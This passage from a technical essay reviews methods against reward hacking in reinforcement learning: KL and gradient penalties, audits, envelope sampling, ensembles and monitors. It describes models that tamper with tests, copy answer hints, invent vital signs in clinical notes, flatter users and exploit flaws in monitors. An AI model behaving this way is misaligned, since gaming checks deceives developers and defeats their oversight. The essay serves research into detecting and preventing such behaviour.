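Staying close to the reference model is much less useful when that model lacks the skill being trained. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the generator to draw between one and nine objects and then asked it for ten. The starting model drew ten objects correctly 1 percent of the time. After training, it succeeded 28 percent of the time with no penalty, 27 percent with a KL weight of 0.01, and 9 percent with a weight of 0.04. The selective method reached 38 percent. The counting reward was correctly specified, so the heavier penalty mainly limited an improvement people wanted.

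### Reasoning models without the penalty

Several developers stopped using the penalty when they trained reasoning models in 2025. Ackermann and colleagues note that Z.ai and the Allen Institute for AI left it out of their recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, while Moonshot kept it in Kimi K2's for stability. Mistral dropped it from Magistral's because the policy moved far from the starting model anyway, and keeping a second copy of the model in memory to calculate the penalty wasn't worth the extra computation.

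There is also a good argument for dropping the KL penalty when a program checks the answers. Developers use the penalty partly to keep a policy's outputs in the range where the reward model is accurate, but a program that compares a final answer with the known result applies the same rule however unusual the reasoning is. The penalty also discourages the long chains of reasoning that reinforcement learning is supposed to produce, because the starting model rarely writes them.

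The argument for dropping the KL penalty depends on the verifier being right. If the verifier accepts tampered tests, it does so however far the model has moved from the reference model, and without the penalty nothing keeps tampering near its original rate. But restoring the penalty protects the model mainly on problems it can already solve.

Suppose that on an easy problem the reference policy gives a correct answer half the time and tampers with the test 1 percent of the time. Both pass, so the penalized optimum keeps the ratio of correct answers to hacks at 50 to 1 for every β, and about 2 percent of accepted answers are hacks. On a hard problem, the reference policy might find a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts and still tamper 1 percent of the time. Hacks then outnumber correct answers 100 to 1. With a reward of 1 for passing, the penalized optimum tampers about 3 percent of the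 time at β = 1, 60 percent at β = 0.2, and 99 percent at β = 0.1. A strong penalty keeps hacking rare on the hard problem, but it also prevents the model from learning to solve it.

Developers can leave out the KL penalty and still guard against errors in the reward. The regret-based method of Wang and colleagues has no explicit KL penalty and measures the KL divergence only to set how large an error in the reward model it allows for. In their tests, its gold score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, an older training algorithm.

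### Favoring flat solutions

The gradient penalty in the table of win rates is the strongest evidence here against the idea that generic fixes rarely correct a faulty reward. It needs no new judgments about which answers are good, and it beat the KL penalty at every model size. Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL term in the training objective with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient:

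J_proxy(π) − γ‖∇J_proxy(π)‖².

The gradient measures how fast the expected proxy reward changes as the network's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, narrow or broad. But a narrow peak has steep sides, so a policy that avoids steep gradients is less likely to climb it.

To apply the penalty, the program calculates the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, and calculates the gradient again. If the two gradients differ a lot, the surface curves sharply there, and the program corrects the update. In one experiment, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

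Their argument that flatness makes the reward more accurate has three steps:

1. Penalizing the gradient leads training to broad peaks, where small changes to the weights barely change the proxy reward.
2. Small changes to the weights produce slightly different answers, so on a broad peak, answers that are close together rarely get very different proxy scores.
3. If the true reward is smooth, as they assume, a large difference between such scores is an error, so a policy on a broad peak runs into fewer errors of this kind.

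The last step gives a lower bound on how badly the proxy predicts people's preferences. Reward models learn by minimizing a loss that is high when they assign a low probability to the answer people preferred. Let P be the probability that two answers from the policy are within a distance δ of each other but have proxy scores that differ by more than K. Let L be the most that the true reward can change per unit of distance. Then the proxy's loss exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

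2[σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² · P,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and K is larger than Lδ. For example, suppose close answers can differ by at most 0.5 in true reward, but for a tenth of all pairs, the answers are close and their proxy scores differ by more than 2. The bound is then 2(0.881 − 0.622)² × 0.1 ≈ 0.013. That is small next to the loss of 0.69 from guessing at random, but it is only a minimum.

Under the bound, sharp differences between similar answers prove that the proxy is wrong, but their absence doesn't prove that it is right. The full argument assumes that actions vary continuously and that the policy picks them from a normal distribution, while a language model chooses among separate tokens. It also requires a measure of distance between answers under which the true reward is smooth. Ackermann and colleagues think distance in meaning is a reasonable choice, but they concede that the true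 reward in mathematics may not be smooth. For example, "7 × 8 = 56" and "7 × 8 = 57" are almost the same text, but only the first is correct.

Their experiments support the link between flatness and accuracy more strongly than the theory alone would. In the school mathematics runs without a penalty, the gradient grew as the model began to hack its judge. In a separate summarization task, they could check the reward model against a larger gold model. With a strong gradient penalty, the reward model judged the trained policies' answers more accurately than the starting policy's. They saw no such improvement with a KL penalty.

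The summaries also gave a result that the formula for the KL optimum can't explain. In theory, repeatedly replacing the reference policy with the current one is only equivalent to weakening the penalty. In practice, these resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no fixed KL weight tested did as well. The paper attributes this to flatness, since the gradient and the reward model's errors both shrank late in each round. Resets improved two of the other three models by 8 and 16 points and made almost no difference to the fourth.

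With a weak judge on the mathematics problems, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty for the 0.5B model as well as the 1.5B one, by 41.0 to 24.2 percent. The researchers didn't tune either penalty's strength for these runs, so a better KL weight might have narrowed the gap. The gradient penalty also let them use a smaller judge, since a 0.5B model trained with the penalty and a 1.5B judge did about as well as one trained with a 4B judge and no gradient penalty.

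Some of the gradient penalty's benefit comes from better optimization. When a program checked the answers, the penalty still raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 72.9 to 75.7 percent. On a harder set of mathematics problems, ordinary training at first improved accuracy at every difficulty level but then lost some of that gain on the hardest questions, while training with the penalty kept improving on them. But the penalty's gain was far larger with the weak judge, so most of that gain came from avoiding the judge's errors.

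The method depends on those errors being narrow peaks, which the proxy does not guarantee. In the Boat Race, the lap, the loop and every mixture of them earn the highest possible proxy return, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero for all of them.

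## Corrections that add information about the true objective

The Boat Race reward doesn't distinguish the lap from the loop, but a person who watches one run of each can. If generic fixes fail because information is missing, adding a little of that information should work where those fixes don't. Which information a developer adds should also matter, because judging behavior that the proxy already scores correctly won't fix its errors elsewhere.

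### Auditing accepted answers

Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone can't guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers. As a remedy, they propose auditing some of the answers that the verifier accepted to find out whether they are really correct.

A developer could simply train the policy to give the audited hacks less often. But hacks and correct answers depend on the same network weights, so an update that makes hacks rarer may make correct answers rarer too. The correction that Moya and colleagues designed limits this side effect. Each round of training has five steps:

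1. The policy answers some questions, and the verifier accepts or rejects each answer. From the results, the program estimates g, the direction of change in the weights that raises the acceptance rate fastest.
2. An auditor checks each accepted answer with a known probability ρ.
3. The program estimates h, the direction that raises the probability of a hack fastest. Each hack the auditor finds counts 1/ρ times, to make up for the hacks nobody checked.
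4. The program removes the part of h that points along g, which leaves h⊥ = h − (g·h/‖g‖²)g.
5. The program updates the weights along g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

A small step along h⊥ leaves the acceptance rate unchanged because h⊥ is orthogonal to g. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct answers.

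Suppose a network has only two weights, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.4, 0.5), so h⊥ = (0, 0.5). The table gives the rate at which each probability changes when λ = 2.

| Update | Accepted answers | Hacks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward only (g) | +1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Unprojected correction (g − 2h) | +0.2 | −0.42 | +0.62 |
| Projected correction (g − 2h⊥) | +1 | −0.1 | +1.1 |

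With these numbers, hacks become rarer under the projected correction only if λ is above 1.6. If h pointed in the same direction as g, h⊥ would be zero and the correction would have no effect.

Moya and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated task with eight prompts, each with 16 correct answers, 16 hacks and 16 rejected answers. They compared four methods, all starting from the same policies. The projected correction made hacks rarer and correct answers more common throughout training, while the unprojected one at first made both rarer. Hacks became more common under ordinary training and the gradient penalty, which used no audits.

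The audits in this task covered a fixed set of answers. Hacks remained common when the set was small and nearly disappeared only when it was much larger.

The researchers then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve digits in the answer. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the model had imitated a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. The table gives results on new prompts, averaged over five training runs.

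| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

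Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing, and kept about 97 percent of the gain in correctness. Partial auditing worked better here than in the simulated task, probably because the auditor picked answers at random, so every hack had some chance of being checked.

The projection mattered less than the labels. After five rounds, the projected correction scored 85.0 percent on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6 percent for the unprojected one, but the unprojected one caught up by the end.

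This was a favorable test because the model had one main way to cheat and used it often from the start, and the audit labels were always right. If only one accepted answer in 1,000 were a hack, 72 audits would have about a 7 percent chance of including one. Audits during training would find the hack more easily as it became more common, but by then the model would have partly learned it. Full auditing checked 293 of the 320 answers in each run. A developer who can audit that many answers could use the audit results as the reward, and Moya and colleagues didn't compare their correction with this simpler option.

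In the Boat Race, audits wouldn't need to reduce the visible reward. For a boat that already earns the maximum, g is zero, so the projection leaves h unchanged. If the boat still sometimes goes forward from an arrow tile, audits that mark looping runs as failures would make it loop less often and complete the lap more often.

### Which answers to label

Experts' time is expensive, so a developer may want to correct a faulty judge with a few expert labels before training the policy. Labeling only the starting model's typical outputs may not fix the judge, because it may already be accurate on those but wrong about outputs that are rare now and will become common once training rewards them.

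Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose *envelope sampling* for this problem in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They assume that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the judge's scores. For each output, they calculate the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within that distance. They choose outputs for labeling in proportion to these probabilities.

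Suppose a policy trained on the current judge would give a wrong answer 10 percent of the time and the right one 90 percent of the time. If the judge's errors could change an answer's odds by a factor of up to 20, the wrong answer's probability could be as high as 69 percent and the right one's as high as 99 percent. Sampling answers in proportion to these upper limits would show experts the wrong answer 0.69/(0.69 + 0.99) ≈ 41 percent of the time.

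The method comes from a bound on how much a developer loses by training on the corrected judge instead of the true reward, with both scored by true reward minus the KL penalty:

loss ≤ C · Var(true reward − corrected judge) / (2β).

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, and the variance measures the judge's remaining error on outputs like those experts labeled. C is the largest factor by which a policy trained on a plausible reward could produce an output more often than experts see it. Envelope sampling minimizes C.

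In one experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge preferred answers that agreed with the user. The model could give only the right answer or the user's answer. Its error rate rose from 3.1 percent to 37.7 percent after optimization against the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues then replaced the judge's score with the true one for every answer they labeled. The error rate after optimization was still above 33 percent with 256 labels on typical answers, but only 2.1 percent with 256 labels from the envelope.

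Those labels corrected only the exact answers they covered. In a more realistic experiment, a few labels had to correct the judge on unlabeled answers too. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it favored notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned. Another model was given eight labeled notes and rewrote the judge's instructions. The last column gives the average quality of the trained model's notes on a scale from 0 to 1.

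| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Eight typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight notes from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both corrected judges had learned from eight labels, so the number of labels can't explain the difference. About 1.6 percent of typical notes contain three or more invented vital signs, so a sample of eight has an 88 percent chance of including no such notes. Labels on notes without the error add information about the true objective but don't correct the reward.

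The good labels mostly prevented harm, since quality ended barely above where it started. The quality scores came from GPT-5.6 Terra, so they may differ from the scores physicians would give. Dandapanthula and colleagues also concede that a developer usually can't verify the assumption that the judge is close to the true reward.

### The written reward as evidence

Designers can't label behavior in a setting they never thought of. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), offers a way to prepare for such settings. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designers wanted in the training setting. Let r̃ be the reward they wrote and r a possible true reward. Bayes' rule gives

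P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r) · P(r).

To fill in the term P(r̃ | r), the method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work where they expect to use them:

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(κ · J_r(π_r̃)).

J_r(π_r̃) is the true return that a policy maximizing the written reward earns in the training setting. The constant κ measures how reliably designers choose a good written reward.

The paper's example is a robot that crosses different kinds of terrain. The designers considered grass and dirt but forgot about lava, so the training maps contain none. Any value for lava would have led to the same behavior on those maps, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava's true value, even if it assigns lava a value of 0. The robot evaluates each plan under many possible values for lava and chooses the plan with the best worst case.

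Suppose a path over one lava tile saves 5 points, and the true value of the tile could be −10, 0 or 10. A robot that trusts the written value of 0 takes the path. The cautious robot takes the detour because the path could leave it 5 points worse off. If the lava is harmless, this caution loses 5 points. The same caution would also keep the robot away from valuable new things.

The method requires no new labels. Its extra information is an assumption about how people write rewards and a list of features they might have overlooked. Neither comes from the proxy's scores, so the method isn't a generic fix.

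The assumption fails for CoastRunners and the Boat Race because their rewards favored the wrong behavior on the tracks where the systems trained. If maximizing the written reward makes a boat loop on its training track, the formula raises the probability that the designers wanted it to loop, so someone would still have to add that the looping was a mistake.

### Errors that every reward model shares

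If a reward model is wrong mainly because it extrapolates, separately trained models may extrapolate differently, so their disagreement can be a sign of error. Coste and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), scoring each answer by either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, they reduced it, and combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it.

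Suppose five reward models score a strange answer 5, 5, 5, 1 and 0. Averaging the scores gives a reward of 3.2, but using the lowest score gives 0, so the policy gains nothing from that answer. If all five models give a padded answer a 4, both methods give a reward of 4.

Eisenstein and colleagues found this second kind of failure in *Helping or Herding?* (2024). Ensembles of reward models did better than single models, especially when the members differed in pretraining and not just in fine-tuning. But some reward hacking remained because every member made similar mistakes. Members that learn from the same human judgements tend to share the judges' mistakes. For example, additional reward models trained on the single-camera comparisons of the robot hand would probably all have preferred the hand that only appeared to grasp the object.

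*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when several value estimates disagree, and also when the people who rated the behavior disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer hacking incidents in gridworlds, with simulated raters and no access to the true reward.

The method assumes that the expected error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement, so low disagreement implies a small error. This assumption fails when all the estimates share the same mistake. In the Boat Race, separate value estimates would soon converge on 50 points for the loop. That value is correct for the visible reward, so their agreement would not reveal that the reward is misspecified.

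### Hedging against a range of rewards

Designers can also hedge against errors in the proxy without identifying any of them. Wang and colleagues minimize the policy's largest possible regret across all rewards within a fixed distance of the proxy, whereas the more common approach is to maximize the policy's lowest possible score.

Suppose three answers have proxy scores of 3, 2.5 and 1, and their errors total at most 1 point. Maximizing the worst-case score splits the probability evenly between the first two answers. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives the first answer 75 percent and the second 25 percent, because it makes more use of the proxy's ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that minimizing worst-case regret does at least as well as maximizing the worst-case score whenever the proxy ranks the answers correctly.

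Reward hacks typically break that condition. If the first answer is a hack worth 0 and the other two scores are right, the error is three times what the method allowed for, and the regret policy averages about 0.63 points, compared with 1.25 for the even split.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with each, using the same software and proxy reward model. A separate gold model stood in for the true objective. The table gives the largest improvement in the gold score during training, averaged over five runs.

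| Method | Best gold improvement |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 |
| Penalty on unfamiliar answers (BSPO) | 0.96 |
| Reward model trained to ignore irrelevant details (InfoRM) | 0.87 |
| Worst possible score | 0.79 |
| Worst possible regret | 1.43 |

None of these methods trained directly on gold scores. But Wang and colleagues used a gold model to estimate the size of the proxy's errors and to tune the regret method's other settings, so information about the true objective still influenced the results. The worst-score method received the same error estimate and had the lowest result in the table, so this information helped only when the method used it well.

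The ensembles did worse than plain PPO, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier success. One reason may be that the table compares each method at its best point in training. Ensembles should help most after that point, when ordinary training starts to lower the true score.

### Monitors and deliberate loopholes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared interventions on a model trained with a known loophole in its reward. They also trained the model without the loophole and used the hacking rate from that run as a baseline for each intervention.

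Some of the interventions used a monitor, a separate check for hacking. One monitor was the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which added its own judgement of whether an answer involved cheating. This information was fairly cheap. A funding page for the project on Manifund, *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, lists $884 for the monitor's calls out of $7,909 in computing costs.

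*Steering RL Training* reports that the trained model sometimes learned to exploit flaws in the monitors. Once a developer penalizes what a monitor detects, the monitor becomes part of the proxy reward, and a hack it misses still earns as much reward as before. The post also warns that single training runs can be misleading, and that running several was critical to understanding how an intervention performed.

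It matters how different the loopholes in such a comparison are. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses two environments for Qwen3-4B. In one, the model can overwrite the tests for its code, and in the other, it earns part of its reward for flattering the user in a medical conversation. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses both kinds of hack and adds a third task, writing biographies. A monitor that compares test files before and after a run would detect overwritten tests but miss the flattery.

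### Is the claim true by definition?

A critic might say that this argument is unfalsifiable, because generic fixes add no new information by definition. When such a fix works, a defender can always find information in it afterwards, perhaps in the reference policy, the tuning or an assumption about the errors.

The objection is fair for the proofs, because their conclusions follow almost immediately from their assumptions. But the proofs don't establish how often real reward errors meet those assumptions. The claim that generic fixes *rarely* correct a faulty reward is about real errors, and it predicts which fixes will transfer from one task to another.

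A generic fix should stop working when the reason for its success no longer holds. For example, the gradient penalty helped against a weak judge but not in the simulated task by Moya and colleagues. An audit should keep working on new kinds of error as long as the auditor can recognize them. It would be evidence against the argument if a method with settings fixed in advance corrected many unrelated reward errors without using new information.

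*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes the strongest candidate so far. A language model assigns probabilities to the tokens in its prompt as well as those in its answer. The method adds a KL penalty that keeps the trained model's predictions on the prompt close to the reference model's, but it doesn't restrict the answer. With the reward unchanged, hacking stayed below 3 percent on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100 percent, and true accuracy was as good or better.

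This is good evidence against a strong version of the claim. The paper's analysis suggests that models learn to hack partly by changing how they represent the prompt. If so, the penalty may work because the reference model already interprets the prompt roughly as its author meant it. That interpretation is information about the true objective and would explain why one method helped on three tasks.

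Other candidates have a narrower range. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalize answers that look unlike the starting model's. They tested this on several language models and many datasets, but the fault was always in a learned reward model, which is likely to be least accurate on unusual answers.

Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to the training prompts of their number puzzle: "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Two models cheated almost every time during training, but almost never after the sentence was removed. A developer could add such a sentence without knowing which answers are hacks. However, the models could have a low cheating rate without having learned to solve the puzzles, and a result from one puzzle isn't enough to establish that the method transfers to other tasks.

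The text version of the Boat Race would be a harder test for the prompt penalty. Its prompts leave out the goal, so the reference model's interpretation of them contains little information about whether to sail laps. If the explanation above is right, the penalty shouldn't turn a looping model into a racing one there. If it did so reliably, and also worked on other tasks where the prompt leaves out the goal, the argument from missing information would need revising.
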